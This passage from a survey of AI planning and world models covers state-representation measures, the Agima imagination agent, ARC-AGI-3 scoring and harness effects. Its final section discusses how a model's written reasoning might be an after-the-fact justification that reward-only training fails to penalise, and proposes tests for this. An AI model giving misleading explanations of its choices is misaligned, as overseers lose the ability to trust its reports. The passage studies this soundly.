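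In the two-room example, the move sequences "right" and "right, back, right" both end in the room with the box. The researchers would label each place 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a few labelled sequences and record its predictions for the rest. They would then repeat this with new random labels. A network that represents places should give two sequences that end in the same place the same label every time, whatever the labels happen to be. This suggests two measures:

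respecting states = how often sequences that end in the same state get the same prediction

distinguishing states = 1 − how often sequences that end in different states get the same prediction

Both are necessary, since a network that always predicted 1 would score perfectly on the first and 0 on the second.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which in the simulation follows Newton's law of gravitation. Its predictions were poor, and the law that best fitted them was nonsensical and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

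In the board game Othello, similar networks tended to generalise according to the legal next moves rather than the full position. That is enough for predicting legal moves, the task they were trained on. But two positions with the same legal moves can require different play later, so the shortcut may fail when the agent has another goal. Value-equivalent models have the same weakness. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that scored better on their measures were better at learning new tasks about the underlying state.

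These transformers learned to predict sequences without rewards or written reasoning. A reasoning model can write down a rule and apply it step by step, so it might get the right force from Newton's formula even if its immediate guesses were inconsistent. The findings are therefore better evidence about what networks learn from sequence prediction than about what reasoning models can work out. They still give a reason to doubt that models that predict accurately on familiar tasks will do so on unfamiliar ones.

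### Imagining a plan and rejecting it

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, an agent that looks ahead using both text and images. It is a single network of 14 billion parameters that can read and produce both. Before acting, it proposes a move, draws the board it expects to result, proposes the next move from that drawing, and so on. The network therefore serves as both the policy and the world model.

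The researchers first trained Agima on recorded solutions that they had rewritten as examples of looking ahead. Some examples follow a single plan to its end. In others, called *branching*, the agent pauses at certain moves, imagines an alternative that would make the puzzle unsolvable and rejects it. In *forward thinking* examples, it imagines two complete plans and picks one. For comparison, the researchers also trained a version without imagination, using the same solutions but leaving out the intermediate pictures.

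In the first test, an agent trained on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes had to solve puzzles with four. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the agent had to choose several moves before seeing the real board again. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general-purpose models that were not specially trained for the task.

| Moves chosen at a time | Agima | Agima without imagination | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
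|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 10 | 26 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 23 | 4 |
| Whole solution | 19 | 0 | 21 | 13 |

Imagination greatly improved Agima's success, but success fell once Agima had to make ten moves without seeing the real board. At ten moves, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better. The low scores of the general-purpose models may partly reflect trouble reading the pictures. In a maze, another network trained to output only actions beat Agima by 85% to 59% at three moves at a time, but did worse than Agima at five.

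To find out whether Agima uses its pictures, the researchers replaced them during the test. Its success rate at five moves fell from 40% to 1% with grey images and to 0% with copies of the last real board. Some of this drop may have occurred because the images didn't fit the proposed moves and confused Agima. But replacing Agima's pictures with correct ones raised its success rate from 37% to 81% in Pacman, so the content of the pictures does affect its play. In Sokoban, correct pictures raised it only to 43%. Agima's remaining failures there seem to come mostly from its choice of moves rather than from wrong predictions of their effects.

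Practice at comparing plans helped on box-pushing puzzles, where the consequences of a bad push appear only later. Agents had to commit to a whole solution. Forward thinking raised Agima's success rate from 22% to 60% with two boxes and from 39% to 48% with three, but made no clear difference with four (27% without it, 24% with it). Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74% of the two-box puzzles but only 19% of those with four.

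These results came before any reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the agents with GRPO on ordinary three-box puzzles, rewarding only success in the real game. The version without imagination improved to about 15% on its training puzzles but stayed close to zero on the harder test puzzles. The versions with imagination improved on both, including on four-box puzzles, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. The rewards adjusted only the agent's words, so the improvement came mainly from how it used its predictions.

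The examples had taught the agent to decide at the start whether to follow one plan or compare two. After 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, it usually imagined one plan, judged the outcome and looked for another only if it expected the first to fail. On the three-box puzzles with delayed consequences, it considered a second plan 83% of the time before this training and 22% afterwards. The branching version came to examine more alternatives, especially at points where a wrong move could make the puzzle unsolvable.

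The researchers checked the agent's judgement by carrying out the first plans it rejected. By the end of training, between 95.5% and 100% of these plans failed, depending on the set of puzzles. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent can correctly predict that a plan will fail without having tried it. However, the check covered only rejected plans, so it doesn't measure how often the agent approved a plan that then failed. The prediction is also simple, since a plan in Sokoban either solves the puzzle or doesn't, and the rules and goal were the same as in training.

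### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 changes both the rules and the goal. It is a set of short puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out from the screen what the controls do and how to win. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and nothing moves between turns. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, and assumed that players had only basic notions, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

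Each game has several levels. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on a level with the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (person's actions / agent's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 0.25 for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 0.01. Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first five can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average over all the games.

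The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard test setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% on a setup that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing memory. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the new model had scored 100%. If that score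 comes from OpenAI's setup, it is only 0.1 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

The setup, or *harness*, is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The version of the standard harness that OpenAI examined in July deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large rise.

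Some of the early failures also had little to do with foresight. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched, cleared every level of all five text games without being told the rules. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial, but the model could evidently discover and use rules when it didn't have to read a grid.

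### Foresight or efficient exploration

An action counts the same whether the agent takes it to learn how the game works or to carry out a plan. Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 actions. One agent uses 4 actions to experiment and then wanders to the goal in 16. Another uses 12 to experiment and then follows a perfect plan of 8. Both match the person's total and so score 1, although only the second clearly planned ahead.

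Some features of the games make foresight more important. Thinking uses no actions, so an agent gains by working out a plan first. The designers also checked that a player acting at random would win a level less than once in 10,000 tries. *Schema* (2026) describes how later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. An agent that has learned those mechanics can then plan new sequences of familiar steps in arrangements it has never met.

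With OpenAI's memory tools, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could hardly have done this by trying whole plans until one worked. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually carries out solutions about as efficiently as people do. This suggests that weaker models struggled mainly with discovering the rules, and less with using them to plan.

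Astra's notes support this. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and planned to extend one, retract another and then shorten the first. In a separate test, where it could write and run programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. An agent that builds a simulator from its own observations, searches in it and corrects it is model-based in the full sense, whatever its network does internally. However, being able to run code makes this task much easier, and the human players could not do so.

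High scores could also come from training on many similar games, which would make the test games less novel. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this and reports signs of it on the earlier ARC puzzles, where Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code although the prompt didn't mention it. The designers therefore made the private games quite different from the public ones. Every game has simple, deterministic mechanics and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

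The agent also has to work out what counts as winning. Most of the agents in earlier sections were told this or had already been rewarded for it. But a game doesn't give different endings different payoffs, so the score measures how well the agent finds a winning plan, not how accurately it would predict the payoffs of several winning plans.

### Does the written reasoning show how the model chose?

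When a language model writes that one plan would fail and then picks another, the written reason might not be why it made that choice. The chess network Leela can look ahead within a single forward pass, without writing anything, so a language model might also choose an action internally and then write a justification for it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the result doesn't penalise a misleading explanation if the action works.

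*Train an Imaginative Agent* includes a test of this kind, in which replacing the pictures the agent saw changed how it played. This shows that Agima's imagined outcomes contribute to its choices, but not that they are the only influence. Agima's written verdicts were also unreliable before reinforcement learning. On the three-box puzzles with delayed consequences, it had predicted that its first plan would fail in only 31.7% of the cases where it went on to consider a second, although the first plan actually failed in 61.0% of them. It often considered a second plan simply because its examples had two. After training, it always predicted failure before looking for an alternative, so its written reason at least matched its behaviour.

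OpenAI's experiment also suggests that written reasoning affects what a model does later, since GPT-5.6 Sol played much better when it had access to its earlier reasoning. However, OpenAI changed how the harness handled old material at the same time. The reasoning may also have helped mainly as a memory of how the game works, in which case it need not accurately explain why the model preferred one action to another.

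The amount of reasoning is also a poor guide to performance. With OpenAI's memory tools, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low". Long private reasoning was evidently unnecessary for most of these games, but Astra could still write notes, so these scores don't prove that it planned without words.

A more direct test would be to edit the model's prediction of an outcome in its written reasoning. If Agima had written that a push leaves a box stuck, researchers could change the text to say that the box reaches its target, then let the agent continue. If it then chose that push, the written prediction would have helped determine the choice. If it still avoided the push, something other than the text would be responsible. ARC Prize can't run this test on Astra's private reasoning because OpenAI's system passes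 it between turns in a form that outsiders can't read.
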